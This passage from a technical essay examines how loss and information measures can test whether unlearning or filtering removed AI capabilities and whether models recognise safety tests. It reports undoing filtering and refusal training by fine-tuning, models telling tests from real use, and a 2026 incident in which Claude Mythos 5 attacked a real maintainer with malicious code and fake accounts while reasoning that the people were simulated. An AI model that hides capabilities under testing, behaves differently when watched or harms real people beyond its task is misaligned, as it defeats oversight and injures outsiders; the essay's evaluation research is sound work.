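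They measured how much knowledge had leaked into the rest of the model by converting its loss into an equivalent amount of training data. They used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. One model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

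In a larger experiment on Wikipedia, the unwanted subject was biology. After deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the loss of a model trained on everything, as did a strictly filtered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that loss is only a proxy and that their models were too small for direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

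Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with repeated training steps that deliberately raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters, all compared with a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
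| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU raised the loss on medical answers the most, but its effect was almost as easy to undo as the effect of filtering alone. The initial rise in loss was therefore a poor predictor of how long the protection would last.

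The last column probably understates how much medicine the models would have to relearn. The model with filtered documents matched the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A text that short can't contain much of the medicine that filtering removed, so most of the improvement probably came from learning how PubMed articles are written. The unfiltered model wasn't fine-tuned this way. In a longer run of roughly 16 million tokens, the suppressed model's loss on PubMed fell below the unfiltered model's early on, but at the end its loss on medical answers was still higher than that of the model with filtered documents.

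### Compute-equivalent loss

Some filtering studies express a rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in training computation. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models with different amounts of computation and plotted their loss on medical text. They used this curve to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

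These ratios can make a modest change in loss look enormous. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%. Then

slowdown = (loss of filtered model / loss of unfiltered model)^20

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher. A 5% error in the measured loss would change the estimated slowdown by a factor of about 2.7. The exponent here is only an example, but errors in loss have a similar effect whenever loss falls slowly as computation increases.

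The equivalence also holds only for the text on which the researchers measured the loss. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation would be bad at everything, whereas the filtered model keeps most of its general ability and could use it to learn from new medical text. So a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much computation.

Rathi and Radford recognise that loss may overstate how well their method works, because one version ignores the loss on medical tokens during training. They therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. With either kind of filtering, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free-form answers to medical questions, token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold, while document filtering had a smaller effect. These results are better evidence of missing medical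 knowledge than the slowdown alone.

### When elicitation fails

A researcher may try to elicit a dangerous capability with prompts and fine-tuning, fail, and conclude that the model lacks it. The strength of that failure as evidence depends on how often the same methods would succeed if the model had the capability. The researcher can estimate this by password-locking a comparable but harmless skill, as described in the previous section, and trying to elicit it without the password.

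Suppose the methods succeed on a fraction r of these models, and the researcher initially thinks that the probability of a hidden capability in the target model is p. After a failure, the probability is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p]

If the prior probability p that the model has a hidden skill is 50%, a failure to unlock it lowers that probability to 9% when the methods unlock nine in ten hidden skills, but only to 41% when they unlock three in ten. Testing the methods on a few locked models leaves their success rate r uncertain. Even if they unlock all of 10 locked models, r could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a failure on the target model would lower the probability to 21%.

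The calculation assumes that the target would hide its capability in much the same way as the locked models. In particular, if the suspected capability would come from pretraining, the locked models' hidden skill should too. When Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by fine-tuning and then applied two of their unlearning methods, retraining brought back less than 35% of the original accuracy, which may be close to guessing. For facts from pretraining, it brought back 88% or more.

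The researcher should also use several kinds of elicitation. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing certain questions even when someone removed the direction associated with refusal from their activations. These models still refused at least 88.8% of the time under that attack, while three models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning overcame the refusals in all six. Someone who had tried only the first attack might have concluded that the specially trained models didn't know the answers.

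### How much training, and for whom

No fixed number of examples or bits proves that a capability is absent, because an actor with enough data and computation can train it into almost any model. A useful claim includes the largest amount of training that failed to produce the capability and compares it with the amount a particular actor could carry out.

In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on 628 four-option answers, which contain at most 1,256 bits, restored most of the facts that unlearning had hidden. The main attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 150 million tokens of fine-tuning data, which the models saw twice. At 2 bits per token, the data contain about 300 million bits. A capability that returns after about a thousand bits was probably latent, and one that still hasn't returned after hundreds of millions of bits was probably missing from the weights.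 The first conclusion requires a control model to rule out that the task is simply easy to learn, as the previous section explained for excess description length.

Whether a capability counts as absent also depends on who is trying to use it. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't fine-tune it, so the relevant tests are worked examples, different question formats and documents in the context. For someone who has downloaded the weights and can write a few dozen examples, the model's failure after fine-tuning on 1,000 good examples would be meaningful evidence of absence, provided the same training had unlocked comparable hidden skills.

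The same failure would mean little for a group with a large collection of relevant text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100, since a fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on one H200 processor. The computation needed to restore their own largest protein model's performance on viruses cost between $47 and $79. These figures leave out the cost of finding the data and the skill needed to use it, which may be the larger obstacles. A group that can afford to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need the released one.

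A model may also lack a capability in its weights but gain it when a user supplies the missing knowledge. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. However, they note that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model's help to use it. Whether they do is again a question for the kind of comparison that Hong and colleagues made.

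Developers have sometimes taken precautions without establishing that a model had a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues quote examples from 2025. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Under such a policy, a failed elicitation attempt justifies weaker protections only if the developer has good evidence that the attempt would have revealed the capability if the model had it.

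## Judge claims about situational awareness

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. A model that could recognise a test might hide a dangerous capability, or behave well only during the test. Researchers use the term situational awareness for the knowledge this requires. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines it by three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, it can recognise which of these stages it is in, and its knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model connects the knowledge to itself.

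They explain the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions a medicine that the actor must take every day, he won't go looking for it.

To measure situational awareness, it is more useful to ask whether a model knows facts about itself, whether it can tell tests from real use, and whether it acts on the difference. A loss comparison can provide some evidence about each, but each needs its own text and baseline.

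### Facts about itself

Suppose a researcher tests whether model A has learned that company A trained it by comparing its loss on "Company A trained me" with its loss on the same sentence naming company B. If the losses are 3 and 8 bits, the gap is 5 bits in favour of the true sentence. This gap could arise because the web contains many copied conversations with company A's earlier chatbots. Any model trained on recent web text might then have a lower loss on the company A sentence, even if company A had no part in making the model.

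The researcher should therefore repeat the measurement on other models of similar date and skill. A control model that finished training before model A's release could not have learned about it from public text, and a much weaker one might have retained little of what it saw. With C as the control model and L as the loss on a statement about model A,

self-knowledge gap = [L_A(false) − L_A(true)] − [L_C(false) − L_C(true)]

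If model C's losses also favour company A, by 4 bits, only 1 bit of model A's 5-bit gap is left to explain. Public text won't help every model equally, so one control is not enough. If five controls have gaps ranging from 1 to 6 bits, model A's gap is not unusual.

Even a clear difference may mean little for a chat model, because developers often train such models to give their own name and maker. The model might have learned one sentence without connecting it to anything else it knows. A better test uses facts that appear in public documents about model A only in the third person, such as the length of text it can process. A low loss on "Model A can process 200,000 tokens" but no difference on "I can process 200,000 tokens" would suggest that the model knows the fact about model A but doesn't connect it to itself. As with the reversal curse, the researcher should try several wordings before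 treating the lack of a difference as evidence of ignorance.

A developer can also fix the baseline in advance. Suppose the developer invents 20 facts about a model, such as its internal code name, chooses between two versions of each by coin flip, and adds documents with the chosen versions to the training data. A model without this information would need 20 bits, on average, to encode the choices. If the trained model needs only 8, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model without the information would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of saving 12 or more bits. If the documents used only the third person, the developer can then test whether the model applies the facts to itself by asking about them in the first person.

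### Recalling a description and acting on it

A low loss on a description of a model shows that the model can recall the description. Berglund, Stickland and their co-authors tested whether models could also act on one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of the chatbots' answers. They then gave it a chatbot's name and a question in English, and checked whether it followed that chatbot's description.

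After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the automatic scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they improved much less at acting on them. The task was harder when the prompt gave only the name of the company behind the chatbot, because the model then had to combine two documents, and the best score was 9%.

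These models are several generations old, so their low scores are not evidence of what current models can do. But the experiments show why loss on a description is weak evidence about behaviour. A model could predict every word of "Pangolin answers in German" and still reply in English when told that it is Pangolin.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues measured the effect of the documents on behaviour directly. They fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-7B on the same data, except that one version never saw the documents about Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both to write film reviews as Pangolin, with

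reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 training steps, the version that had seen the documents wrote 88% of its reviews in German, and its average reward was 9.16. The other version never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. Since the researchers decided which version saw the documents and repeated the experiment with 50 combinations of random seeds, the documents must have caused the difference, which comparing losses on the documents could not have shown.

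### Telling tests from real use

To find out whether a model can recognise tests, the researcher shows it conversation transcripts, asks it to label each one "test" or "real use", and measures its average loss on the correct label. The researcher chose the mix of transcripts and so knows the entropy of the label. Subtracting the loss from that entropy gives a Barber–Agakov lower bound on the mutual information between the transcript and the label.

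If half the transcripts come from tests, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A loss of 0.6 bits then shows, subject to sampling error, that the transcripts contain at least 0.4 bits about the label on average, and that the model can use this information when asked. With 1,000 independent transcripts and a standard deviation of 0.8 bits in the loss per transcript, the standard error is 0.025 bits, so the 95% range is about 0.35 to 0.45 bits. The range should be wider if many transcripts come from the same few benchmarks.

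What counts as a low loss depends on the balance of the labels. If 90% of the transcripts came from tests, the entropy of the labels would be only 0.469 bits, and a loss of 0.6 would be worse than ignoring the transcripts and always predicting a 90% chance of a test. A model can also recognise every test and still have a high loss. If it is 99% sure that every transcript is a test, its loss on balanced labels is 3.33 bits. Mentioning tests in the question can produce such a bias. If the bias is uniform, the researcher can remove it in the same way as for the earlier model that always answered yes.

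Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had twelve models classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

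An AUC is unaffected by uniform bias, but it doesn't measure information in bits. It can be converted to bits if the scores for tests and for real use follow normal distributions of equal width. With balanced labels, an AUC of 0.89 then corresponds to about 0.40 bits and an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.16 bits. The best of these models might therefore achieve roughly the example's loss of 0.6 if its probabilities were well calibrated.

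Some of that information may be unrelated to recognising tests. In this collection, 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the transcripts from real use. The rest were agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task with tools. Labelling every chat a test and every agent session real use would already give an AUC of 0.60.

Li and colleagues also found that the scores depend on which model wrote the transcript. Six models judged real coding sessions involving each of the same six models. All the judges rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like tests, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. If one model wrote all the tests in a collection and other models wrote most of the real transcripts, a judge could get a low loss just by recognising writing styles. The 0.4 bits would still be a valid bound for that collection, but they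 would be evidence of that ability rather than of situational awareness.

This effect remained even when the judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages in each session. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge. When that is impossible, a researcher could adapt conditional probing by supplying the writer's identity on both sides of the comparison. The baseline is then the entropy of the label given the writer, so only information beyond the writer's identity counts.

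An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUC on it was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. The higher human score suggests the transcripts contained information that the models did not use or did not report. It isn't clear whether newer models match the human baseline, because the AUC of 0.89 comes from different transcripts.

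### What a model notices without being asked

The 0.4 bits in the example don't show that the model would consider the question without being asked. Li and colleagues treat the result of asking as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A model that concealed its awareness would have a high loss on the label, just as a model with no awareness would.

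A model can identify a test much more often when asked about the purpose of an exercise than when not asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. When the researchers afterwards asked an open question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test in 45% of runs.

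In principle, loss can also measure whether a model considers, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A researcher could insert "This may be a test" into the model's reasoning and compare the loss on that sentence in tests and in real use. But a model could express the thought in thousands of ways, so it is usually easier to sample the reasoning and count how often the thought appears.

Such counts also need a baseline, because models sometimes mention tests even in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

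Researchers can use probes to look for awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe result like this shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it. The probes may also have picked up differences in topic or style. *Xeno-Interpretability* suggests treating evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena, because what a probe finds in the activations is sometimes only weakly related to the model's output.

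### When a model learned a fact

Activations can also contain information about a model's own training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages, each on questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not connect the string with anything from pretraining. Afterwards, they recorded the model's activations for a new question about each string. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups lay along a straight line in the order of training.

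A linear probe distinguished first-stage strings from last-stage strings with more than 90% accuracy, including strings the probe had not been trained on. If the two stages are equally common, 90% accuracy requires at least 0.531 bits of information per string, as much as the witness's report contained about the coin. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels or used a model trained on all the groups mixed together from the start.

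The model could learn to report this information. The researchers trained a model that had been fine-tuned in two stages to identify which stage a string came from. It was right for 79.8% of the strings left out of this extra training, which requires at least 0.27 bits per string. Those bits must already have been in the weights, because the extra training contained no answers for the tested strings. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would use the information without such training.

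An alternative explanation is that the model fits recent material more closely, and the probe detects only the resulting low loss or high confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training new probes on subsets in which early and late strings had similar distributions of several statistics at once, and comparing them with probes trained on random subsets of the same size. Matching seven statistics of the model's output scores, including their entropy, affected accuracy beyond the effect of random subsetting at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching the likelihoods of earlier tokens had almost no effect at most positions. Matching the entropy and perplexity of sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but left it well above chance.

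So confidence explains at most part of the signal. According to the abstract, differences in loss do not seem to explain it, but the list of matched statistics doesn't include the loss on the correct answers about each person. Matching that loss would be the most direct test, and without it the case against loss as an explanation is weaker.

A group's position on the line reflects how much the model trained on it as well as when. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further towards the "recent" end. After 30 more passes through all the groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last, but with only about 63% accuracy.

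These findings also apply to the positive controls recommended earlier. The model's activations may distinguish control facts added by fine-tuning from facts learned in pretraining, even if its loss is the same on both. A probe that finds the control facts might therefore be detecting recent training, and might miss facts learned in pretraining.

### Acting on the difference

To show that a model behaves differently in tests, a researcher needs to compare its actions in tests with its actions in real use. Even an important difference between them can look small when measured in bits.

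Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of tests and in 20% of an equal number of real conversations. The entropy of whether it breaks the rule is 0.544 bits when the setting is unknown and 0.504 bits when it is known. The gap is only 0.04 bits, although the model breaks the rule four times as often outside tests. The two rates are much more informative than the gap for a decision about safety.

A difference in rates between tests and real use doesn't show that the model recognised the tests, because the two usually involve different tasks. To show that, the researcher has to keep the task the same and vary only the evidence the model has about whether it is being tested.

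AISI did something similar after an incident in July 2026. It had given Mythos 5 access to the real internet for an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

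Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model often works from a summary of its earlier steps, and they edited this summary to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. With about four of these signs, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

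The added evidence changed the model's answers long before it visibly changed its actions. A researcher who measured only the loss on the correct answer would have concluded that the model understood its situation, and might have wrongly expected it to stop attacking. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. But this mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, clearly showed the mismatch.

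The model's explanations are also doubtful evidence of what it had recognised. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the project had to be part of the exercise because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

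They also placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all newer Anthropic models. But the newer models also identified the exercise as an alignment test much more often, so the comparison can't show whether they were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

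A model that recognises a simulation can also behave worse than it would in real use, because its actions there have no consequences. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way about real people.

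Changing a model's awareness directly gives better evidence about cause. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering activations associated with test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research from the same year in which the awareness models expressed in words had only a limited effect on their behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study of 25 models, only five of which complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. These findings are compatible if a model's written remarks about being tested do not reliably reflect the internal distinction that affects its actions. In that case, an evaluator who removes those remarks, or selects tests that produce few of them, may leave the effect on behaviour unchanged.
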